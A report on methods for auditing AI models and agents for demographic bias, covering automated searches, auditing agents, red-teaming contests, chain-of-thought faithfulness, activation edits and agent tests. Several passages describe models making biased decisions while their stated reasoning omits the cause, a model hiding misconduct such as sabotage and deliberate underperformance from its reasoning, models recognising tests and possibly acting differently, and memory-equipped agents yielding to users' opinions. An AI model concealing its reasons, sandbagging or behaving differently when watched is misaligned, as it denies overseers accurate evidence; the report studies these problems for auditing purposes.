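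The search found few unexpected biases. Only six of the 52 effects concern something other than sex, race, ethnicity or religion, and several of the rest are the same bias in different wording. One model favoured candidates for a software job who spoke Spanish, which the job description hadn't asked for. In loans, three models favoured applicants with better English and two favoured a formal tone. Finding each effect that an ordinary demographic audit would have missed cost about $840. That is still cheap for a lender, since fluency in English is a poor guide to whether someone will repay a loan, and a preference for it would work against immigrants.

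To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and hide the reason. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. The loan search, run five times on one model, found a gender bias every time and the preference for good English four times. The method can't find a bias that o3 doesn't suggest, unless auditors add it to the list themselves.

The 30% filter can also hide biases from anyone using the results to choose a model. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported bias in admissions, but it mentioned demographic factors so often that the filter had removed 87% of the candidate features. An applicant who loses a place because of a bias is no better off if the model discloses it, so an auditor concerned with outcomes should test those features as well.

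*BiasScope* (2026) describes a way to use a model's mistakes to search for new biases. The models it tests grade other models' answers, and their known biases include a preference for longer answers. A teacher model studies the grader's errors and its explanations for them, proposes new biases, and keeps those that hold up in further tests. This could suggest biases that nobody would think of from reading the inputs alone, but the search has to begin with a list of known biases.

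### Auditing agents

An auditing agent has more freedom. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model receives a short instruction and invents a situation. It then plays the user and simulates the tested model's tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. This approach should suit tests of agents, because the auditor can simulate a candidate database or an inbox.

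Petri's published results so far include little about demographic bias. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes tests with 181 instructions per model, and the findings it discusses concern help with misuse, deception of users and drastic actions that nobody requested. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of hidden preferences in models, explains that Petri's original instructions and scoring guide target misaligned behaviour and therefore miss many preferences. The study replaced both and instructed the auditor to ask short, separate questions and rewind after each one, because long conversations tended to obscure the preference.

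Petri's judge scores individual transcripts, so it will miss a bias that shows only when someone compares runs. To find one, the auditor would have to rewind to the start, change the name and replay the task many times. Petri's rewind function allows this, but someone has to instruct the auditor to do it.

Tests with planted biases can also overstate how well auditing agents would work in practice. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor tried to identify biases that researchers had built into clinical models, but it started with ten answers that already showed the bias, which a hospital wouldn't have. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that what an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material it receives, so two audits of one model may report different amounts of bad behaviour.

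A striking transcript also doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, a limitation that Hartmann and colleagues point out in adversarial testing generally. To measure frequency, Anthropic built a companion tool, Bloom, which it describes as generating many scenarios for a single behaviour. If auditors using Petri found an agent asking one group for more documents, they could follow up with Bloom or an ordinary matched-pair test.

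### Crowds and bounties

People who live with a stereotype can spot biases that a model's list leaves out. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest run by IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency, in which 54 experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural bias in four models. They first named the biases that mattered most in their own countries, with India's experts adding caste and South Korea's adding physical appearance. The participants then flagged 2,209 responses, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them. About 86% of the accepted responses took only a single prompt to produce.

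Questions that framed a bias in positive terms were particularly effective at eliciting biased answers. For example, asking which province in South Korea has the prettiest people worked better than asking which has the ugliest. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted findings and English for 31%, which suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, although the participants' language skills also affected the split. All the findings were written answers to people trying to elicit bias, so they show what a model can be led to write, not how an agent treats applicants.

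Bias bounties pay outsiders to find biases in AI systems, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes, all American. Twitter ran the first in 2021, on a tool that cropped photographs. The US Defense Department held one on a language model in 2024, and the winner reported that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

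Twitter's contest awarded more points for harms that affected more users, which gave contestants less reason to investigate harms to small groups such as trans people. Most winners across the contests had technical backgrounds, even where anyone could enter. Twitter is the only company in the survey to have held a public contest on its own AI tool. Other companies may fear bad publicity or the work of checking many weak reports.

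| Search | Who suggests the biases | Reported cost | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas of everyday decisions | GPT-5.4, guided by a list of activities | $1,500 to pay 500 participants; cost of model calls not given | How agents treat real users |
| *Biases in the Blind Spot* | o3, after reading 30 applications per task | $5,043 for seven models and three tasks | Features o3 doesn't suggest; openly stated biases |
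| Singapore challenge | Local experts and online volunteers | Not given, but "very resource-intensive" | Unequal decisions; how common a bias is |
| Bias bounties | Contestants | $7,000 to $24,000 in prizes for most contests, plus staff time | Harms to small groups; people without technical skills |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because a bounty's prize money doesn't include the hours that losing contestants worked for nothing.

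Human and automated searches can also be combined. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures of all kinds in shopping agents, with and without help from an AI that suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The help raised the share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and participants often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. A company that recruits people for their independent judgment may do better to let them record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

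## Checking stated reasons and internal representations for hidden bias

Comparing decisions can take thousands of runs when a bias is small. It would be much less work to read an agent's explanation of a single decision, or to look inside its model for signs that the applicant's race played a part. Both can provide useful evidence, but an auditor still needs the comparison to know how far to trust that evidence.

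### Reasons that fit either decision

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text the same way they generate any other text. Nothing forces it to include every influence on the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision. An agent that rejects a candidate for "limited leadership experience", as in the earlier example, may describe the CV accurately and still leave out the effect of the name.

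In 2023, Turpin and colleagues studied this problem by looking at models that follow a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Value Leakage* (2026) that recent models often ignore such hints, which makes the test less informative. They instead used questions where a model might prefer one answer. In one, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and adds that money will go to a good cause if the estimate doesn't exceed 40 million. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. A reader might suspect bias from these revisions, but the model kept saying in its reasoning that it was giving its honest estimate.

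The same thing happens with demographic cues. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

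Commercial models are also harder to audit because companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary omits a factor, the full reasoning could have omitted it too, or it could have been lost in summarizing.

### How often do models mention the cue?

To measure disclosure, Arcuschin and colleagues took the pairs in which the decision flipped and had another model check whether either explanation cited the trait as a factor. Dismissing the trait as irrelevant counted as citing it, but repeating the applicant's name didn't. The checking model agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 samples. When it was wrong, it had usually counted a mention where the humans saw none, so it probably missed some hidden biases.

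Models differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. For instance, Grok noted that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. It counted this in the applicant's favour in university admissions but called demographics irrelevant in lending. That disclaimer is no more reliable than not mentioning race, since a model can call race irrelevant and still decide differently when the applicant's name changes.

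Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make it disclose more of its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with a related model that wasn't, and found the same number of unstated biases in both on loan applications. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one task.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and the answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in the answers' bias. Stereotyped reasoning is therefore worth following up, but reasoning that looks unbiased is weak evidence that the decision is unbiased.

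A model's stated reasoning may be becoming less useful for detecting hidden bias. OpenAI reported that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaves, its reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of it, and that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains. The tests covered misconduct such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance, and the system card reports no equivalent tests for demographic bias. OpenAI concluded that auditing methods need to go beyond the chain of thought.

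### From a bare prompt to a realistic one

The most thorough study of hidden reasons in hiring is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks varied the names and pronouns on real CVs from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about equal opportunity.

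When the prompt contained little else, the instructions seemed to work. The study's four open models, whose weights anyone can download, had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

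Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used instead. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones or women over men. The largest was about 12 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

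Nobody has established why the instructions stopped working. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but removing it left gaps of a similar size. Gaps also appeared with material from General Motors and Palantir.

High acceptance rates may partly explain why names made less difference with the bare prompt. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates with that prompt, which left little room for a name to matter, and between 40% and 83% with the realistic one. Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. As a rough calculation, a shift in log odds that produces an 11-point gap around a 40% acceptance rate would produce a gap of about 5 points around 87%. Mistral's gap with the bare prompt was only 2 points, so the high acceptance rate could account for some of the change but probably not all of it. An auditor who finds no bias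 should therefore report the agent's acceptance rate, because an agent that accepts nearly everyone will look fair on almost any measure of its decisions.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. Neither check found any mention of race or sex in the conditions where the gaps were significant. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it favoured black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, changing the demographic cue flipped the decision, with no acknowledgement of the cue in the reasoning. Some of these flips were presumably random, so there was no influence to acknowledge, but random flips don't produce a consistent gap, so the cue must have caused others.

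In one pair, the model received the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. In both responses, it praised about 20 years of experience and raised the military background and unpolished format as concerns. It decided that Williams's skills were transferable and recommended an interview, but treated the same background and format as grounds for rejecting Baker.

### Do the hiring results hold up?

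Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the same CVs and found smaller gaps of 3 to 5 points in the same direction. Their models reasoned before answering, which probably explains some of the difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on new candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

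This study also provides the best evidence on whether developers' training causes models to overcorrect. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and its developer's norms. The advantages for women and black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability more than doubled. However, the models had hardly responded to qualifications before alignment training either, and the weight they gave to qualifications grew three- to fivefold. Part of the increase therefore comes from models responding more strongly to everything in the profile. Overcorrection remains a plausible explanation for the larger advantages for women and black candidates, but it can't explain the larger penalty for disabled people.

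The effects may have shrunk in the newest models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) re-scored CVs with stated or implied demographic cues and found no statistically significant effects for GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the cues altered their shortlists no more than rerunning the same test did. According to the study, this doesn't prove the models are unbiased, because variation between runs could hide a bias.

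### Activations and directions

A model's internal calculations might still represent race even if its explanation leaves race out. As a model reads a CV, it converts each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, and they have found that models often represent a concept as a direction in that space, so that moving a point along it makes the model act as if the text contained more of that concept.

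To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks gave a model short texts about people with typically white or typically black names. The texts came from the dataset that Tamkin and colleagues built for DiscrimEval. The procedure at each layer was:

1. Average the activations over all the texts about white people, and separately over all those about black people.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, then scale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives the direction, *u*.
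3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model is reading a real CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* · *u* is the distance of *v* along the direction. Suppose, to simplify, that each activation has only two numbers, and that the averages are (3, 5) for white names and (1, 5) for black names. Only the first number differs, so *u* is (1, 0) and *b* is 2. If Todd's CV produces (3.4, 7) and Tamika's produces (0.9, 7), the edit turns both into (2, 7). The model can no longer use that direction to tell the two CVs apart, and the second number, which might represent the applicant's experience, stays the same.

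Karvonen and Marks did this for both race and sex, at every token and layer. They used the midpoint because setting the distance to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit fixed, and what else it changed

The edit reduced the gaps in the realistic hiring tests to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. This is impressive because the directions came from short, model-written texts that are very unlike the CVs.

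The edit also worked when the CVs had no names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than race, but the edit, which was built from names, shrank the gap. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

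The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of all candidates accepted under the realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

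Most of the models lost little general ability, but the changes in acceptance rates are more troubling. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the edit had only raised the less favoured group to the level of the other, the overall rate would have risen by half the gap between them, or about 6 points at most. The edit must also have made the model generally more lenient. The experiment doesn't show whether the additional candidates were any good.

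An employer that uses a model through an API can't make this kind of edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. Only the developer could make it to closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models.

### Edits that fail and proxies that survive

Other attempts have had less success. In a 2025 study that Karvonen and Marks describe, Nguyen and Tan erased a set of race-related directions from two small models. This removed about half of the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) added directions to a model's activations to reduce bias. This raised accuracy by an average of 12.6% on two benchmarks, one of them BBQ, but caused a 3.9% drop on MMLU. Like any BBQ score, the improvement is weak evidence about how a model makes decisions such as whom to interview.

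The clearest mixed result comes from medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. They looked for the feature that best predicted from hospital notes whether a patient was black, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

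Turning this feature up raised the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Turning up the equivalent feature for white patients changed the share by 9 points or less. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a factor. However, the feature also responds to gunshot wounds, so turning it up may directly add an idea of violence. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of race less cleanly than changing one word in a patient's notes would.

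Switching the feature off reduced bias on a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were black. A prompt warning against stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching the feature off reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes, switching it off didn't reliably reduce bias.

The texts researchers use to find a direction also affect what it captures. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes turning race and gender directions up and down in small steps and checking whether a decision changes. It derives the race direction from sentences in African American and mainstream white English, and the gender direction from ChatGPT's sentences about gender stereotypes. A change in the decision could therefore reflect dialect or a stereotype rather than the group itself.

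An edit for one trait can also leave another bias unchanged. Karvonen and Marks neutralised only race and sex, so they did not test whether their edits affect the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found. In one open model, Olmo-3-32B, Wang and colleagues found that alignment training had shifted the effect of race and sex towards hiring by the final layer, and the effect of disability slightly against it. In the safety part of the model's training data, material supporting equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar material about gender and 40% less common than material about race. This might explain the difference, but nobody has retrained the model on more balanced data to check.

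Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that still listed details such as languages and clubs. CVs with markers associated with Chinese candidates, including Mandarin and robotics clubs, did better than those with other markers. A robotics club may be a real qualification for an engineering job, so an employer can't simply tell the model to ignore everything that hints at a group. An auditor could vary such details within matched sets of CVs and check whether a preference for robotics clubs persists in jobs where they are irrelevant.

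### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A finding of no bias may mean little if the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". BBQ's questions are probably easy to recognise as a test because they are so openly about stereotypes.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests included 10 items from KoBBQ, a Korean version of BBQ, and 11 from DiscrimEval, but the study gives no separate figure for either. It also measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, which they may not do unprompted.

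System cards report how often models suggest, unprompted, that they may be being tested. According to OpenAI, the outside tester Apollo Research ran tests of deception and sabotage and found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI suggests treating such results much like those of a test whose questions the model saw during training.

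These percentages depend heavily on the grading scale and instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) had a model grade responses from the Olmo 3 family for signs of awareness that they were being tested. The grader found some sign in 57% to 67% of responses when it used a scale from 0 to 100, but in only 3% to 6% when it used a scale from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

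No published study appears to show that recognising a test changes a model's demographic bias score, but studies of other kinds of behaviour suggest that it might. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal directions associated with evaluation awareness. Awareness could also have contributed to the difference between bare and realistic hiring prompts, since the bare ones look more like a test. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this, and the difference in acceptance rates is another possible explanation.

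A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly casts doubt on results that show no bias. Both CVs in a matched pair look equally like a test, so a model that only became more careful would be more careful with both, which shouldn't create a gap between them. But a model that suspects a fairness test might also favour whichever group it expects the tester to worry about, creating a gap that doesn't exist in real use.

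An auditor can check for both effects. She can run the same matched sets with and without a sentence saying that the run is an evaluation, and see whether the gap changes. She can also recalculate the gap after leaving out every run whose reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI did the second check for severe misconduct in simulated coding work. Astra had 53% fewer violations than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned being tested. The improvement therefore wasn't explained by cases in which a model said it was being tested. OpenAI hasn't published a check like this for a demographic test.

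## Tests of agents that take many steps or use tools

In a matched-pair test, the tester decides everything the model reads, whereas an agent chooses much of what it reads. A hiring agent, for example, picks its own search terms, opens only some of the CVs, and writes notes that it rereads later. A candidate's name can therefore affect what the agent reads as well as what it decides.

Vohra and Ravikiran had models return some of their hiring, lending and triage decisions in the format of a tool call. This is a useful check on whether the format matters, but the model still made one decision about a text that the testers had written, so the method doesn't test how an agent behaves over many steps.

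### Where treatment can differ before the decision

An auditor of a full run has to compare what the agent did along the way.

| Where treatment can differ | What to log | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Search and retrieval | Search terms, all results, which ones the agent opened | Share of each group's records that the agent retrieved and opened |
| Choice of tool | Every tool call and its settings | How often the agent ran, say, a full background check instead of a quick one |
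| Evidence demanded | Each request for proof, and what the file already contained | Requests per case, and the share of cases decided without any |
| Handing a case to a human | When and why the agent handed it over | Hand-over rate, waiting time, and what the human decided |
| Retries | Each failed step and what the agent did next | Number of attempts before the agent gave up |
| Price or option taken | The full list of options, and the agent's choice | Price or rank of the choice within the same list |

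The log has to include what the agent passed over. If a search returns 100 women and 50 men and the agent opens 30 CVs from each group, it has opened 30% of the women's CVs and 60% of the men's, but a log of only the opened CVs would show equal numbers.

Retrieval can also fail a user even when the model itself makes no mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks in Santali, a language spoken mainly in India, about a benefit scheme. Search tools favour well-documented languages, so the system either answers from an English circular or gives no answer.

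Handing a case to a human might save the applicant from a mistaken rejection or add a week's delay, so the auditor should follow the case to its end. Requests for evidence also need to have real consequences in the test. They had none in AgentFairBench, where Morla and colleagues found no consistent difference between groups.

### How small differences add up

Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time for one group of users and 97% of the time for another. The ratio between the groups at each step is 0.97 / 0.98, or 0.99. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the task, the two groups' chances of success are

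0.98^40 ≈ 0.45 and 0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

The ratio is now 0.66. It drops below four-fifths once the task reaches 22 steps.

A test of a few hundred single steps would very likely miss this. For the same 80% chance of detection as in the earlier sample-size examples, an auditor needs about 3,800 single-step trials per group to detect a gap of one percentage point at this level, but about 160 full runs per group to detect the gap in completed tasks. The full runs don't save computation, since 160 of them can contain 6,400 steps.

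Real agents rarely meet either assumption. Many notice their mistakes and try again. If the agent repairs half its failed steps for both groups, the chances of success rise to 0.67 and 0.55, and the ratio between them rises to 0.82. If it retries every failed step once, the chances rise to 0.98 and 0.96. But unequal retries can also create a gap on their own. If each step succeeds 97% of the time for both groups, an agent that retries failed steps once for one group and never for the other would finish 96% of the first group's tasks and 30% of the second's.

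Failures can also cluster. If the whole task depends on whether the agent understands the first message, the overall success rates stay at 98% and 97%. If a user's dialect affects only five of the 40 steps, the ratio of the two groups' overall success rates is about 0.95. If some steps favour one group and some the other, the effects may cancel out.

An auditor can't infer an agent's bias over a whole task from its bias in a single step, or the reverse. The atlas by Alexander and colleagues contains only single choices, and they call for tests of whether disparities accumulate across an agent's tasks.

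### A recruitment agent audited in two places

HireX is the closest published match to the hiring agent in this example. Dey and Jensen (2026) developed it with a Danish firm that finds staff for energy and industrial projects, and audited it in their Aalborg University master's thesis, *Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project-Based Recruitment*. HireX turns the job description and each CV into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and retrieves the CVs closest to the job description. A language model then ranks the top ten and explains its ranking to a recruiter, who makes the decision.

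Dey and Jensen used 485 paired male and female CVs with the same qualifications but writing styles that were gendered to varying degrees. They measured bias separately in retrieval and in the language model's screening. Models could infer gender from anonymised CVs. Retrieval was most biased when HireX embedded each section of a CV separately, and less biased when the recruiter entered a full job description instead of a job title. Stronger differences in writing style increased the bias even in the fairer set-ups.

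The two measurements have to be separate because they can give different results. Suppose a database has 50 such pairs. Retrieval returns eight men and two women, and the language model recommends half of each group. The model's impact ratio is 1.00 because it recommends the retrieved men and women at the same rate. Over the whole process, however, 4 of 50 men and 1 of 50 women get a recommendation, a ratio of 0.25. Dey and Jensen list this carry-over from retrieval to screening among the limitations of their audit.

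The recommended setup uses anonymised CVs, embedded as whole texts, with full job descriptions and no additional AI agent to check for bias. The CVs were synthetic and the audit covered one industry, so the same settings may not suit another firm, but that firm could still copy the audit method. A fault in retrieval may be easier to fix than one in the language model.

### The same request from richer and poorer users

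Agents that shop for their users can be tested for first-person fairness, meaning whether they treat those users fairly. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 325,000 runs. The agents could look up details about a user or read the user's emails before recommending five flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The 32 invented users were all named Alex but differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods.

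Every user made the same kind of neutral request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and every agent chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. Any difference in the average price therefore had to come from the agent's choices.

Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where they produced enough valid results. The gap was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance with Claude Opus 4.8, and $92 and $122 with GPT-5.5. On average, the flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended when the agents knew nothing about the user, and the flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less.

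Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users isn't necessarily bad service, because someone with more money may well want a better seat. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a clear instruction solved most of the problem for those two. Stating a price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

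Hiding financial information largely removed the gap, but hiding other details didn't. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see the user's job, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. Limiting access to the inbox could also widen the gap. Gemini's flight gap was $175 when it could open only two emails, compared with $91 when it could read them all. This may be because it chose the two financial emails in 97% of the limited runs, according to its tool log.

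The logs also show a difference between two models whose prices look almost equally fair. Qwen3.5-2B looked up financial information in only 30% of runs, while GPT-5-nano found it but made little use of it. An upgrade that made Qwen better at looking things up might therefore create a price gap, and an auditor who saw only the prices would have no reason to expect it.

The study included only rich and poor users, each user made only one request, and the agents recommended options without buying them. The study also doesn't show how agents respond to race or sex, but an auditor could test that with the same catalogue by keeping the finances constant and changing the name.

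### What a model infers about its user

An agent can act on a demographic trait that the user never stated. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others were stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men or miso soup with Asian people.

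The researchers tested what the models had inferred by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from a model's activations. All three models inferred traits from stereotyped topics, especially gender and race. For some groups, these inferences persisted even when users had stated a different identity at the start. In one conversation, Gemma 2 inferred that a male user was a woman after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design. Some models wouldn't name a trait when the user asked, although the probes could still detect it, so asking an agent about its user is a poor test of what it has inferred. Editing the activations towards the stated identity countered the stereotypes, much as Karvonen and Marks's edits did in hiring.

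These experiments measured guesses and answers, not actions. Guesses become more serious when an agent has memory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an agent can treat a single mistaken inference, such as "likely low income", as a fact about a person in every later interaction. The person can't easily correct it because it was never in an official record.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that even accurate facts, stored from ordinary conversations, affected how agents handled unrelated tasks. Agents with memory made more errors in their tool calls, apparently because personal details influenced the settings they chose. They also gave in to the user's opinion more often, with a failure rate of roughly 37% to 45%, compared with 19% without memory.

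*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models' emotional understanding with questions about invented third parties, so the user's background should have been irrelevant. Yet the models' answers changed with the information about the user in their memory, in ways that favoured privileged users over disadvantaged ones.

An auditor can test for this by adding one sentence to an agent's memory, waiting until the agent has done a few unrelated jobs, and then giving it the task being audited. A comparison run should use a neutral sentence of the same length, because any added text may change what the agent does.

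### When the agent itself has a persona

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, varied the agent's identity instead of the user's. They told three models to adopt one of 23 personas, defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. The models then did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, ran operating-system commands and queried databases.

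The largest drop came in the card game, where DeepSeek V3's score fell by 26.2 points, from 71.2 to 45.0, when its persona was "from Africa". With an Asian persona, it fell by 23.4 points. Scores on the operating-system and database tasks usually changed by only 2 to 5 points.

The other models' results don't fit the simple stereotype that the first result might suggest. Qwen3 lost 23.8 points in the card game with a white persona. GPT-4o-mini did worse with all six racial and geographic personas, and worst with the one "from America". DeepSeek, however, completed more household tasks with a black or Asian persona than with no persona.

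Part of the drop may come from using any persona, whatever its demographics. The baseline runs had no role-play instruction, so comparing against them doesn't separate the effect of role-play from the effect of the persona's demographics. A persona with no demographic content would have been a better control. Some of the smaller differences could also be noise. The household scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a 4-point change would mean a difference of only two tasks.

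Calling a recruiting agent "Maria" could make it better or worse at its job, so the developer who writes its scaffold should test the effect of the name before release.

### Users for whom agents fail more often

An agent can exclude people without making any judgement about them, by working less well for them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In the test, a customer asks an online shop's agent to change or return orders, and a program checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. Each participant tried four tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o.

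The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table shows how often their tasks succeeded.

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 0.83 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 0.76 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 0.64 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 0.78 |

The overall gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The lowest figure, for older AAVE speakers, is the least certain because only 22 of them took part, compared with about 40 in the other groups. Among younger participants, differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

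With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, in 39.0% of tasks compared with 25.2%. It may have misunderstood them, but the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences, since people wrote their own messages and some misread the task. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations with human customers, they attributed 62% of the failures to the customer alone. A tester could isolate the effect of dialect by writing the same messages in both varieties, but the test would no longer measure how well the shop serves its actual customers.

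Newer models still do worse with some kinds of request. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same 74 tasks in a web browser. Another model played four kinds of user, rewording each task and answering the agent's questions. The agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, 50% when the simulated user was an expert and 40% when it was an older adult.

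The comparison between experts and older adults, which has a ratio of 0.80, is more useful because the program that checked the results used the original instructions. But the older adults in the benchmark also had less education and lower incomes than the experts, so age alone may not explain the gap. Older adults also left more requirements unstated, and these omissions accounted for 23% of the cases where they lost points, compared with 6% for experts.

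Experts often asked the agent to stop at a draft so that they could review it, and the checker marked the task as failed even though the agent had done what they asked. This explained 20% of the experts' losses but only 3.5% of young adults' losses, so the published gap between the two groups is probably too small.

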